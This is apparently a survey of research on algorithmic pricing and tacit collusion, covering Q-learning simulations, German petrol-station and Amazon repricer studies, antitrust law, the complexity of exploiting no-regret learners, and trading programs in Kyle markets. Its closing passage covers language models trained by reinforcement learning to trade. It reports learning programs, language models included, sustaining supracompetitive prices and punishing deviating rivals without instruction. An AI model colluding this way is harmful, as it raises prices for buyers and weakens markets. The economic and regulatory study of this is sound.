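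A low-regret learner ends up charging 9 in nearly every round. It sells nothing when the other seller charges 7, but makes all the sales when the other seller charges 10. The other seller earns 150 a round on average, whereas it could earn no more than 100 against this learner by charging a constant price. Buyers pay 8 on average, and the profit gain is 0.67.

The second seller can't punish anyone, because it ignores what the first seller does. The first seller, the learner, isn't making a mistake either, since 9 is its best price. The second seller could earn slightly more by charging 7 a little more often, but not by starting a price war. Its occasional rounds at 10 keep the first seller's price high, which lets the second seller undercut that price in the other rounds.

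### Choosing a program and letting it adapt

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings, whereas a firm would choose the ones it expected to earn the most. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether prices would stay high if firms chose this way. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and sorted them into three types: those that had colluded little with their training partners, those that had colluded but were easy to exploit, and those that had colluded and also did well against an opponent playing a best response.

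Each seller then chose either a type of policy and a learning rate, or a program that started from random values. Luo and colleagues never matched a policy with its training partner. They simulated 10,000 rounds, equivalent to a little over three months of price changes every 15 minutes, and looked for pairs of choices where neither seller would gain by switching.

When both sellers had a cost of 1, in one equilibrium both chose an exploitable collusive policy and let it learn quickly, which gave a profit gain of about 0.70. In another, the sellers chose at random among several collusive options, for a profit gain of about 0.50. High prices can therefore emerge among strangers within months, even when each owner chooses its program in its own interest. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between the trained policies.

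The result depended on costs. When both sellers' costs were 0.8, in one equilibrium they both chose policies that had colluded little, though in another they still favoured the robust collusive type. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, the seller with the lower cost chose the more competitive policies and collusion broke down. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but their sellers couldn't choose different learning settings. Luo and colleagues assume that each seller knows the other's cost and chooses from a short list of policies. A firm that could design a program to exploit its rival might do better than it could with any policy on that list.

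### What each side can claim

Calvano and colleagues found that simple programs reach high prices without messages or instructions to collude, and that undercutting for one round usually doesn't pay. The audit reproduced both findings. Critics can fairly say that the impulse-response test doesn't establish deterrence, because it leaves out the longer plans that a capable opponent would use. But the programs' reactions do make the simplest form of cheating unprofitable, so critics can't yet conclude that those reactions play no part in keeping prices high.

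Calculating best responses for many pairs trained under the original stopping rule would settle much of the remaining disagreement. If the gains stayed near 10 percent, one firm with a better optimiser could profitably break the pattern, though Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result suggests that such a firm may keep prices high instead. If the gains fell to near zero, the original account of tacit collusion would look much stronger.

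## Pricing software in real markets, 2016 to 2026

In a real market, unlike a simulation, an outsider usually sees only prices and may not know which sellers use pricing software. Field researchers therefore have to work out who was using it, and then whether it changed prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany publishes petrol stations' prices, so competitors can watch one another closely and researchers can track every station. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to study pricing software that became widely available there in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred this from the stations' behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain how in a short 2023 article with the same main title.

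For each station, they tracked how many times a day it changed prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They found the week of the sharpest change, or break, in each of these four measures. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

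Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a well-run station might both buy software and earn higher margins. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology. Using only this predicted adoption, they estimated that the software raised margins by roughly 15 percent.

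Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations that had competitors. This is evidence against the explanation that margins rose because the software forecast demand better, since better forecasts should also help a station with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, so a single adopter in a local duopoly had no measurable gain.

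The size of the increase is less certain. Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40 percent in markets where all stations adopted, compared with markets where none did, but an announcement of a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives 30 percent. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 40 percent increase is about 3.2 cents and a 30 percent increase is 2.4 cents. A 2020 draft by Assad and her co-authors reported increases of 9 percent for adoption in general and 28 percent for duopolies where both stations adopted.

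Where all the stations had adopted pricing software, they also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Such quick responses leave a station little to gain from undercutting its competitors.

This is strong evidence that the software softened competition, but it doesn't establish how. A brand that bought software might have decided at the same time to aim for higher margins, and the statistical method would attribute both effects to the software. But that wouldn't easily explain why a station's gain depended on whether its competitors also adopted software. The possibility that competing stations bought the same product is harder to dismiss. Harrington (2024) reports that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, and Assad and colleagues couldn't observe which product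 each station used.

They also could not inspect the programs. Suppliers advertise machine learning and say that most customers let the software run without human intervention. If that is true, the stations may be a real case of what Calvano and colleagues simulated. But the prices would look much the same if the software followed a fixed rule of matching every price cut.

### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

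Much of the pricing software on Amazon is easier to understand, because sellers choose its rules from a form. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon shows one of them, usually the cheapest, in a panel called the Buybox. About 83 percent of purchases go through this panel. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff studied the records of a company that reprices products for Amazon sellers. The records contain 1.3 billion notices of price changes and other updates to offers from August 2018 to March 2020.

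Most of the rules slightly undercut the cheapest relevant competitor until the price reaches the seller's minimum. An undercutting rule then keeps the price there, while a resetting rule raises it to a preset maximum and starts undercutting again.

Repricing at first lowered the prices of sellers that adopted it by about 17 percent and market prices by about 10 percent. Musolff's online appendix, which follows 27,314 offers, shows that the market price didn't move on the first day, then declined over two months as competitors responded. For 4,035 offers with sales records, sales and profits appear to have fallen, though Musolff cautions that the sellers of these offers weren't typical.

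By contrast, when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Prices followed a pattern much like an Edgeworth cycle. Cycles that lasted about a day nearly always reset between 1 and 9 a.m. Chicago time, when raising a price loses few sales. Others were much faster. Amazon and an outside seller of the same running shoe, for example, completed a ten-cent price cycle every 100 minutes on average. The outside seller's margin was about 35 percent, although competition between two sellers of an identical shoe should eliminate nearly all of it.

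Musolff's model explains why such a cycle can be profitable. Suppose production costs nothing, 20 − p units sell at a price of p, and the cheaper seller makes every sale. The monopoly price is 10, which earns 100. One seller always undercuts by 1. The other can't hold the price at 10, but it can choose where the cycle begins and ends. Its best choice is to let the price fall to about 4 and then raise its own price to 16. Serving the whole market at either price earns 64. If one price earned more than the other, the seller could earn more by shifting the whole cycle toward it. Prices on the way down average about 10, the monopoly price.

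Neither seller threatens the other in this model, and the forms that Musolff examined offer no way to punish a rival by dropping the price straight to cost. The cycle also needs two different rules, because two undercutting programs drive each other's prices down to cost, and so do two resetting programs. If sellers meet in random pairs, at most half the pairs can combine the two rules, so the average price across the market can be at most halfway between cost and the monopoly price.

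A seller might switch on resetting when it expects prices to recover anyway, which would make the strategy look more effective than it is. But the repricing company's system was sometimes too busy to carry out every scheduled reset, for reasons that had little to do with the product. On days when a reset went through, competitors' prices were 1.2 percent higher than on days when it didn't, and the Buybox price was 1.9 percent higher. These daily differences are much smaller than the eventual 11.4 percent, but the seller's timing is less likely to explain them.

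Cycling was still rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller using a repricing tool. Musolff's test probably missed some cycles because it required at least seven downward steps in a cycle and at least four cycles in a row.

These programs followed fixed rules and did not learn. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes such programs as typical of online retail. In its laboratory experiment, people filled in a form like those on commercial repricers, and the resulting programs competed in pairs for 50 rounds. Most of the design features tested, including a warning about price wars, raised prices. Average prices were highest when the form offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. A software supplier may have good reason to add such features, since customers who earn more are more likely to keep paying.

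### Faster and slower retailers

Software can also raise prices simply because one seller reprices faster than another. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly allergy medicine prices from the category's five largest online retailers. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one repriced daily, and two repriced early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily repricer charged 10 percent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly repricers charged about 30 percent more.

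A small example shows how speed could cause this. Suppose two shops have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 4 minus its own price plus the other shop's price. If they choose prices at the same moment, both charge 4. Now suppose one shop can change its price only on Sundays, while the other responds within the hour. If the slow shop charges p, the fast shop earns the most by charging (4 + p) / 2. The slow shop knows this, so it earns the most by charging 6, and the fast shop then charges 5.

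| | Both choose at once | Slow shop chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shop's price | 4 | 6 |
| Fast shop's price | 4 | 5 |
| Slow shop's profit | 16 | 18 |
| Fast shop's profit | 16 | 25 |

Both shops earn more, and the faster one charges less and gains the most. The slow shop has no reason to cut its price, because it knows the other will respond before it can win many customers. Neither shop punishes the other or gives up profit now to secure later cooperation, so Brown and MacKay don't call this collusion.

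In a model that Brown and MacKay fitted to the retailers' prices and market shares, these differences in technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, compared with a market where everyone sets prices simultaneously. Those figures assume that the mechanism is at work. The price gaps alone can't prove it, because with only five retailers, the effect of speed is hard to separate from their other differences. For example, the weekly repricers may have more loyal customers or higher costs. The quick reactions suggest fixed rules that respond to competitors' prices, but Brown and MacKay inferred this from timing and didn't see the software.

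*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) presents a model in which a firm that reprices faster and commits to its pricing rule can raise prices on its own, even if its competitor cares only about immediate profit. The faster firm can also earn more than it would in a full cartel.

Who moves first may also matter in the US Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against Amazon, which the agency accuses of raising prices selectively when it expected other retailers to follow. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by a researcher named Kim, using data from November 2024 to June 2025, in which Amazon instead responds to competitors' price changes. Kim doesn't claim that this proves or disproves collusion, and in her model such responses can be profitable without any communication.

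### Shared software and the law

Landlords and hotels often use another kind of product, a supplier's program that calculates prices from large outside datasets. If competing landlords supply private data and follow the program's advice, it can coordinate their rents. Higher rents after adoption wouldn't prove coordination, because a program that forecasts demand well would also raise rents in a boom. As with petrol, it would be stronger evidence if a landlord's rents depended on how many competitors used the same program. Such software may learn from data without learning to collude by trial and error.

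Clark and Ershov report that plaintiffs brought more than 20 lawsuits against the rental-software supplier RealPage in 2022 and 2023, alleging that it let property owners coordinate on higher prices. A law against agreements can deal with such claims because a court can examine the contracts people signed, the data they shared and what they knew about their competitors' actions.

The CMA took this approach in its March 2026 statement. A UK business may break the law if it can reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has said so. The software supplier may be liable too. Businesses face fines of up to 10 percent of annual turnover, and the CMA's leniency policy now covers exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

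Independent learning agents may leave no evidence of an agreement. Each firm can buy its own program, share nothing with its rivals and instruct the program only to seek profit. Schwartz (2026) argues that antitrust law can't reach such accidental collusion without threatening useful business conduct, and proposes a duty of care for the programs' users. Clark and Ershov discuss a proposal to prohibit particular pricing rules, which investigators could look for in a program's code. Such rules would be easier to find in the repricers Musolff studied than in a table of learned values.

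The CMA may also be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation, without having to show that the firms reached any understanding.

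## How hard it is to exploit a learning rival or to plan a cartel, 2005 to 2026

A firm may be able to profit from knowing how a rival's software adjusts its prices. How much it can gain depends on how the software learns. Computer scientists often rate learning programs by their regret, which is the difference between what a program earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by its rivals.

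In the market with 100 buyers, if a rival charges 10, 10, 7 and 10 over four rounds while a program charges 10, 9, 9 and 6, the program earns 300 + 500 + 0 + 200 = 1,000. Charging 9 every round would have earned 1,500, more than any other fixed price. The program's regret is the difference, 500, or 125 per round. A program is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever its rivals do.

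The best-known no-regret method is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. It scores each action by the total that action would have earned so far, then chooses an action at random with probability proportional to e^(η × score), where η is the learning rate. After the four rounds above, a price of 9 has a score of 1,500 and a price of 8 has 1,200. If η is 0.01, the program is e³, or about 20, times as likely to charge 9 as 8. Researchers call such programs mean-based because they rarely choose an action whose score is well below another's. They are predictable, and they react slowly when a long-profitable action starts to lose money.

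### A buyer with no regret

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) showed in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller can extract nearly the full value of the goods from a mean-based buyer. In a made-up example, a seller offers one item per round for 1,000 rounds. The item is worth 1 to the buyer in half the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 4 in a quarter, and only the buyer knows its value in each round. A fixed price of 1, 2 or 4 earns the seller 1,000 in total, half of the 2,000 that the items are worth to the buyer.

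Suppose the buyer's program must decide whether to buy before it learns the price, as a bidder in an auction does. It keeps a separate score for each value it may place on the item, and buys as long as its past purchases at that value have produced a net gain. The seller gives the item away for 900 rounds and then charges 40.

| Value of the item | Rounds at a price of 40 before the program stops buying | Seller's revenue |
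|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 462 |
| 2 | 47 | 474 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 |

The seller collects about 1,935, nearly twice what any fixed price would bring. At each value, the program keeps buying until its losses cancel its gains from the free items. Its regret is zero because it would have done no better by always buying or never buying at any of the three values. But a buyer that stopped after round 900 would have kept free items worth 1,800.

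A rule against paying more than the item is worth would defeat this scheme. Braverman and colleagues also constructed a no-regret program that limits the seller to roughly the revenue it could earn from the best fixed price, so a no-regret buyer is not necessarily exploitable.

### How much more than commitment can earn

Economists compare such schemes with the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, to which the other player best responds. The slow shop that charged 6 on Sundays and let its faster rival respond earned its Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild conditions a strategist can earn at least this much against a no-regret learner. The strategist can do so by playing the same Stackelberg strategy in every round, as Mansour, Mohri and colleagues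 (2022) point out in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*.

If the learner has only two actions, the strategist can't earn more than the Stackelberg value. For example, if the item had always been worth 4, the buyer could only have bought or not bought. The free items followed by a price of 40 would then have earned the seller an average of 4 per round, no more than a fixed price of 4 would. With three possible values, the buyer has eight rules to choose from, such as "buy only when the item is worth 2 or 4", and the seller profits from the order in which the buyer abandons them. Deng and colleagues showed that a strategist can beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner with more than two actions.

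They also found that a learner can defend itself by having no swap regret, because the strategist then earns no more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Swap regret is the amount a program would have gained by replacing one action with another in every round where it used the first. From about round 923 to round 947, the buyer follows the rule "buy only at 2 and 4". Not buying at all in those rounds would have saved it about 450, so it has swap regret even though it has no ordinary regret.

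These guarantees weaken when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the strategist earns less than the Stackelberg value.

In *Adversarial competition and collusion in algorithmic markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) applied the same idea to pricing. Their attacking seller models how its competitors' programs respond, then chooses prices that steer them to its own advantage. Rocher and colleagues call this adversarial collusion, although only the attacker is planning anything.

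### Which learners are hard to plan against

Finding a profitable scheme is easier than finding the best one, as with arbitrage loops. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, even the best plan is easy to approximate. The strategist can do so by playing the best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round. This earns at least the value of the game, the average the strategist could guarantee against any opponent. Because the learner has low regret, no other plan can earn much more. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) use this argument in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* to show that looking one round ahead is nearly optimal. In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) found the exact optimum against a learner that follows replicator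 dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights.

Pricing isn't zero-sum, because two sellers can both gain from higher prices. For games in general, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best plan against a learner that best responds to the history so far. Such a learner can have high regret, so the result left open whether standard no-regret programs were easier to plan against. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that they are not. Against multiplicative weights, every polynomial-time planner falls short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round in some games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this to all mean-based learners that react quickly enough to differences in score, and their result holds even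 if the planner can randomise.

| Game | Learner | Can a fast planner get close to the best plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Any no-regret learner whose moves are easy to compute | Yes |
| Any, under mild conditions | No swap regret | Yes, with the Stackelberg strategy |
| Any | Small, bounded memory | Yes |
| Certain auctions and contracts | Standard no-regret learners | Yes |
| General | Best response to the history | Not to arbitrary precision |
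| General | Mean-based, including multiplicative weights | No, it loses a fixed amount per round in some games |

The learners that are safest from exploitation are therefore also easy to plan against, because the strategist can do no better than commit to a strategy that linear programming finds quickly. The frozen Q-learning programs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit were easy to plan against because they had few enough states for a computer to work out the best response exactly.

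### A game with alarms

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove their result by turning a network of points and lines into a game. The learner has a reward action for each point, and the strategist earns 1 when it "harvests" a point while the learner plays that point's reward action. The strategist must first get the learner to play that action.

In one version, a long set-up phase lowers the score of every action that yields a payoff to −100. The strategist then activates a point for 150 rounds, which raises that point's score to 50. It exploits the point for the next 50 rounds, earning about 1 per round, while the score falls back to 0. Then it moves to another point.

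Each line also has an alarm action, which earns the strategist nothing. The alarm's score is −150 after the set-up phase. Activating the point at one end of the line raises it to 0, which is harmless. Activating both ends raises it to 150, while the point the strategist wants to harvest scores only 50, so the learner plays the alarm instead. The strategist therefore needs a large set of points with no two joined by a line. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard, and so is finding one reasonably close to it in size.

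In the proof, the unavoidable loss equals a quarter of what this schedule would earn on a network with a large enough set. But the games are extremely long, because the number of rounds grows faster than the fourth power of the number of points. A game built from 100 points would last more than 600 million rounds, or over 11,000 years at one move every ten minutes. Yet existing software can usually find the largest set in a network of that size quickly. The payoffs must also be exact, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random noise the result can withstand.

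A strategist's ignorance of a learning seller's payoffs may protect that seller better than computational hardness does. All these planners know the learner's payoffs and its updating rule. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that when the strategist has to discover the payoffs through play, just finding the Stackelberg strategy can take exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner. In the same game, it takes only polynomially many against a learner with no swap regret. Even without knowing the best plan, a seller can try a simple scheme such as free samples followed by high prices.

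### Can a cartel compute its agreement?

A cartel needs a plan that each member will want to follow. In a game played once, even deciding whether such a plan exists can be hard. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows how to turn any logical formula into a two-player game. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 1. Otherwise, its only equilibrium gives both players 0. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives both players a target payoff.

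The problem is easier for two players when the game repeats. In 2005 Michael Littman and Peter Stone published a polynomial-time method for players who care only about their long-run average payoff. The method calculates the lowest payoff each player can force on the other, then finds a sequence of outcomes that gives both players more than that. Each player threatens to punish any departure from the sequence. In the 100-buyer market, the lowest payoff is zero for both sellers.

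Finding an equilibrium of a repeated game can become intractable with three players, because two of them may have to randomise independently to punish the third, and the best way to do so is hard to compute. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010) proved that finding even one equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is at least as hard as finding one in a one-shot two-player game, a problem with no known polynomial-time method.

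Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2014) replied in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* that an approximate equilibrium becomes easy to find if the players are themselves programs with limited computing power. Two of them can then use encryption to agree on a secret random punishment that the third can't predict. The scheme works only if the third player can't break the code, so computational hardness here helps sustain cooperation.

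Sellers of similar products rarely need a complicated calculation to work out how to punish an undercutter, because they can return to the competitive price, however many sellers there are. The hardness results describe games in which the right punishment is hard to find, which isn't the case in most pricing games.

### Maymin's claim about P and NP

The finance scholar Philip Maymin nevertheless argues that hard computation is what keeps markets competitive. Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, considers firms that sell many products while demand shifts in ways they can't observe directly. He sets out three problems that a cartel has to solve and argues that each is NP-hard:

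- finding the prices that maximize joint profit
- telling from prices and sales whether a firm has cheated or demand has changed
- finding the best way to punish a cheat

Maymin says that in standard markets, a firm can find its most profitable price given its rivals' current prices in polynomial time. This is much easier than solving a cartel's problems. If P = NP, patient firms could solve those too, and collusion would be sustainable. If P ≠ NP, he argues, firms can't detect cheating, so threats don't deter it and prices fall to the competitive level.

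The second half of this argument requires more than P ≠ NP, because an NP-hard problem may still be easy in real markets. Maymin therefore assumes that no fast program can detect cheating in the market in question noticeably better than a coin toss. He acknowledges that this assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but argues that it holds in nearly all complex markets.

A more basic problem with Maymin's argument is that firms in his model can detect and punish a price cut without a hard computation. Every firm sees the others' prices after each round, and the collusive outcome is a single list of prices that maximizes expected joint profit, so a firm can detect a cut by comparing the prices it sees with that list. Maymin's proof that detection is hard uses a case in which every firm charges the agreed price, and the hard part is finding a state of demand that would explain the quantities sold.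 Firms don't need to find that state to notice a price cut. They don't need the best punishment either, because they can go back to the competitive price, which Maymin treats as easy to compute.

Patient firms in this model could therefore sustain any known list of prices that earns each of them more than the competitive profit, whether or not P = NP. They might not find the best list, but buyers gain little if a cartel misses the last few percent of profit. Maymin's argument would be stronger if sellers gave secret discounts, since a rival would then have to infer cheating from its own sales. Even then, he concedes that partial collusion can survive if a program identifies cheating correctly more than half the time.

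### Does more computing power mean more collusion?

Maymin expects AI to move markets through three stages as firms' computing power grows. At first, no firm can detect cheating on a collusive agreement, and prices are competitive. Then firms detect some cheating, and collusion alternates with price wars. Finally, all firms can detect it, and prices approach the monopoly level. He predicts that public price data will speed this up and suggests that regulators keep markets complex enough to make collusion hard to compute.

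He cites Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners as early evidence, but those programs solved none of his three problems. Neither did IBM's derivative followers, which ignored their competitors' prices. In both cases the programs' simplicity helped keep prices high, so more computing power could bring down some high prices and help sustain others.

One of Maymin's proposed remedies, making firms change their prices at different times, could easily raise prices. Maskin and Tirole's sellers could sustain the monopoly price while taking turns to set prices, and in Brown and MacKay's model prices rose because one shop repriced more slowly than the other.

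In an earlier companion paper on finance, *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, Maymin (2009) asks whether prices can already reflect all the information in past prices. A trader who can buy, sell or stay out on each of n days has 3ⁿ possible sequences of positions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 days. Checking whether one strategy made money takes a single pass through the data. If P ≠ NP, Maymin argues, traders can't search all the strategies as the data grow, so some profitable patterns will survive. Combining the two papers, he concludes that a market can't be both efficient and competitive.

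Maymin's reply to the objection that traders can use approximate methods is reasonable for finance, where one overlooked pattern may be very profitable. It doesn't carry over to cartels, which can harm buyers without finding the most profitable prices. The supposed conflict between efficiency and competition also depends on treating both as all or nothing. He accepts that markets can come very close to efficiency even if P ≠ NP.

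### An equilibrium that programs can compute but not learn

Programs that learn by playing can also fail to reach an outcome that a computer could easily calculate. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study equilibria in which players' actions may be correlated but no player does better than it could with one fixed action. A computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time by solving a linear program for each pair of fixed actions. But a learner with no swap regret can fail to reach one when its opponent uses a common type of program that adjusts its play gradually.

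The idea behind the proof fits in a small table of the learner's payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| State 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose state 1 lasts for 200 rounds and state 2 for the next 200. A learner with no swap regret plays action 1 throughout the first half and earns 100. In the second half, it can keep playing action 1 for at most 100 rounds, because after that it would have done better to play action 3 every time it played action 1. It must play action 2 in the other rounds, so it earns at least 100 in total. No fixed action would have earned more than zero. The learner's choices therefore carry useful information about the state, although nobody sent it a message.

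Hartline and colleagues conclude that a ban on all implicit exchange of information between pricing programs would also ban competent learning. That seems right for information a program learns from its own profits. But it doesn't justify letting competitors pool confidential data through a shared supplier, a practice for which Hartline and colleagues favour closer scrutiny.

Every one-shot Nash equilibrium belongs to the class of equilibria under study, so learning programs can also fail to reach the competitive outcome without colluding. But the theorem relies on specially constructed games, and Hartline and colleagues cite proofs that some learning programs reach a Nash equilibrium in certain models of price competition. A price that differs from the Nash price is therefore weak evidence of collusion in games generally, but stronger evidence in a market where competing programs of the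 same kind would provably have reached the Nash price.

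## Trading programs in simulated securities markets, 2023 to 2026

A program that trades securities chooses how much to buy or sell, whereas a seller's program sets a price. All traders' orders together move the price of a security, and a trading program usually has no data on who placed which order, so it can't easily detect whether a rival is competing harder. Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether such programs can still earn more than competitive profits.

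### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Most of these simulations build on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Informed traders know what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the net total of all orders and sets the price from it, raising the price when the total is high because informed traders may be buying.

Suppose two informed traders know that an asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, and each unit ordered raises the price by 1. Noise orders average zero. If one trader orders x units and the other y, the first earns x × (12 − x − y) on average.

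| Orders | Average rise in price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4.5 and 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

Orders of 4 are the competitive outcome, since neither trader gains by changing its order alone. Both would earn more if they each ordered 3, because each order also raises the price the other trader pays. But a trader that expects its rival to order 3 earns the most by ordering 4.5.

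If the traders could see each other's orders, the usual condition for repeated games would apply, and they could sustain orders of 3 with a discount factor of at least (20.25 − 18) / (20.25 − 16) = 0.53. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) derive the same threshold. When traders see only the price, they first have to work out whether anyone has cheated.

### Price triggers in quiet markets

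The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described one solution in 1984. Traders all hold back as long as the price stays near its expected level, and all trade aggressively for a while if it strays too far. In the example, the price should rise by 6, and cheating makes it rise by 7.5. That rise is strong evidence of cheating if noise orders typically move the price by 0.5, but hardly any evidence if they typically move it by 5.

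In Kyle's original market, however, lower noise does not make cheating easier to spot. The market maker can infer more from each order, so the price responds more sharply and informed traders have to order less. A cheat's extra order therefore shrinks in proportion to the noise. Tran and Yu calculate that with two traders, this extra order is only a quarter the size of the typical noise when the asset's value is one standard deviation from its average.

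In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) add investors to this market who buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, without reacting to news. They also give the market maker a reason to avoid holding a large stock of the asset. The price then depends less on what orders reveal, so informed traders can trade enough for cheating to be detectable without losing their advantage. Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers can't sustain collusion if noise is high or if the added investors have little weight in the market.

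Q-learners then replaced the informed traders. Each program saw the previous period's price and asset value, and the current asset value. Early in training, when the programs traded mostly at random, aggressive trading seemed most profitable. As all of them adopted it, their profits fell to the competitive level. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learned that trading less aggressively earned more in periods after the price had moved only moderately. Doing so kept later price moves moderate, which sustained the pattern. The programs still traded aggressively after a large price move, which worked as a punishment even though nobody had programmed one.

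### Over-pruning in noisy markets

Q-learners also earned profits above the competitive level in markets where price triggers can't work. Dou and colleagues attribute this to what they call over-pruning, in which a program gives up an aggressive strategy after bad luck and never learns that it was profitable.

Suppose the rival orders 3 and the noise traders either buy or sell 6, with equal probability.

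| Program's order | Profit if noise traders buy | Profit if noise traders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| 4.5 | −6.75 | 47.25 | 20.25 |

The larger order is better on average, but its results vary more. If a program tries it and loses 6.75, it lowers its estimate of the order's value and may not try it again. If it instead earns 47.25, its estimate is too high, but it keeps placing the order and later results correct the estimate. Low estimates therefore tend to last longer than high ones. When all the informed traders become too cautious in this way, each benefits from the others' caution.

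The same market changes can have opposite effects in the two cases. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues also report who loses most.

| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it occurs | Low noise and many information-insensitive investors | High noise or few such investors |
| Effect of fewer informed traders | More collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of less noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
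| Effect of more patient programs | More collusion | Little change |
| Main losers | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

In both cases, higher profits for the programs come with lower liquidity, less informative prices and more mispricing. The example shows why prices are less informative. The asset is worth 12 more than usual, but the price rises by only 6 when the traders hold back, compared with 8 when they compete. In a 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues point out a paradox in markets with price triggers. Informative prices help the programs collude by making cheating easier to detect, but collusion then makes prices less informative.

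Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement and no intent. This is partly a dispute about terms, since economists have long used the word to include tacit coordination. But Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning doesn't meet the stricter definition that Calvano and colleagues use. Its supracompetitive profits come from a shared mistake and don't depend on punishing programs that deviate.

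That makes it more vulnerable to a better program. Dou and colleagues gave every trader the same algorithm and settings. They argue that no firm would choose a better algorithm, because its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This argument isn't convincing, because by the same reasoning no cartel member would cheat. Also, in IBM's simulations, each seller gained by being the first to drop the simple pricing program that had kept profits high.

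The market is also much simpler than a real exchange. Each asset lasts one period, and the informed traders know exactly what it will be worth. Dou and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept, so the results are better evidence about which conditions matter than about how much real investors lose.

### What reinforcement learning teaches a language model

Tran and Yu asked whether language models trained to trade would punish a rival that began trading more aggressively. They trained small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned high profits. In some runs a model played against copies of itself, and in others against a fixed program. They also tested thirteen models that received written instructions but not this training.

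Tran and Yu's test refines the forced price cuts that Calvano and colleagues used. They copy a running market, including the random draws still to come, and make one agent in the copy trade more aggressively or cut its price for one period. Since the two versions are otherwise the same, any difference in the rival's later behaviour should be a response to that change. When they copied a market without changing anything, the models they ran on their own servers gave the same answers in 94 to 98 percent of cases.

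Tran and Yu first ran the test on Q-learners in a version of Kyle's market without the information-insensitive investors. The programs' orders had moved 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, and their profits 46 percent of the way. Even a full cartel of two earns only an eighth more than the competitive profit. But a forced deviation was profitable and brought no reaction from the rival. The cause was over-pruning, which disappeared when they also updated each program's estimates for orders it hadn't placed. With a tenth of the noise, rivals did react, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

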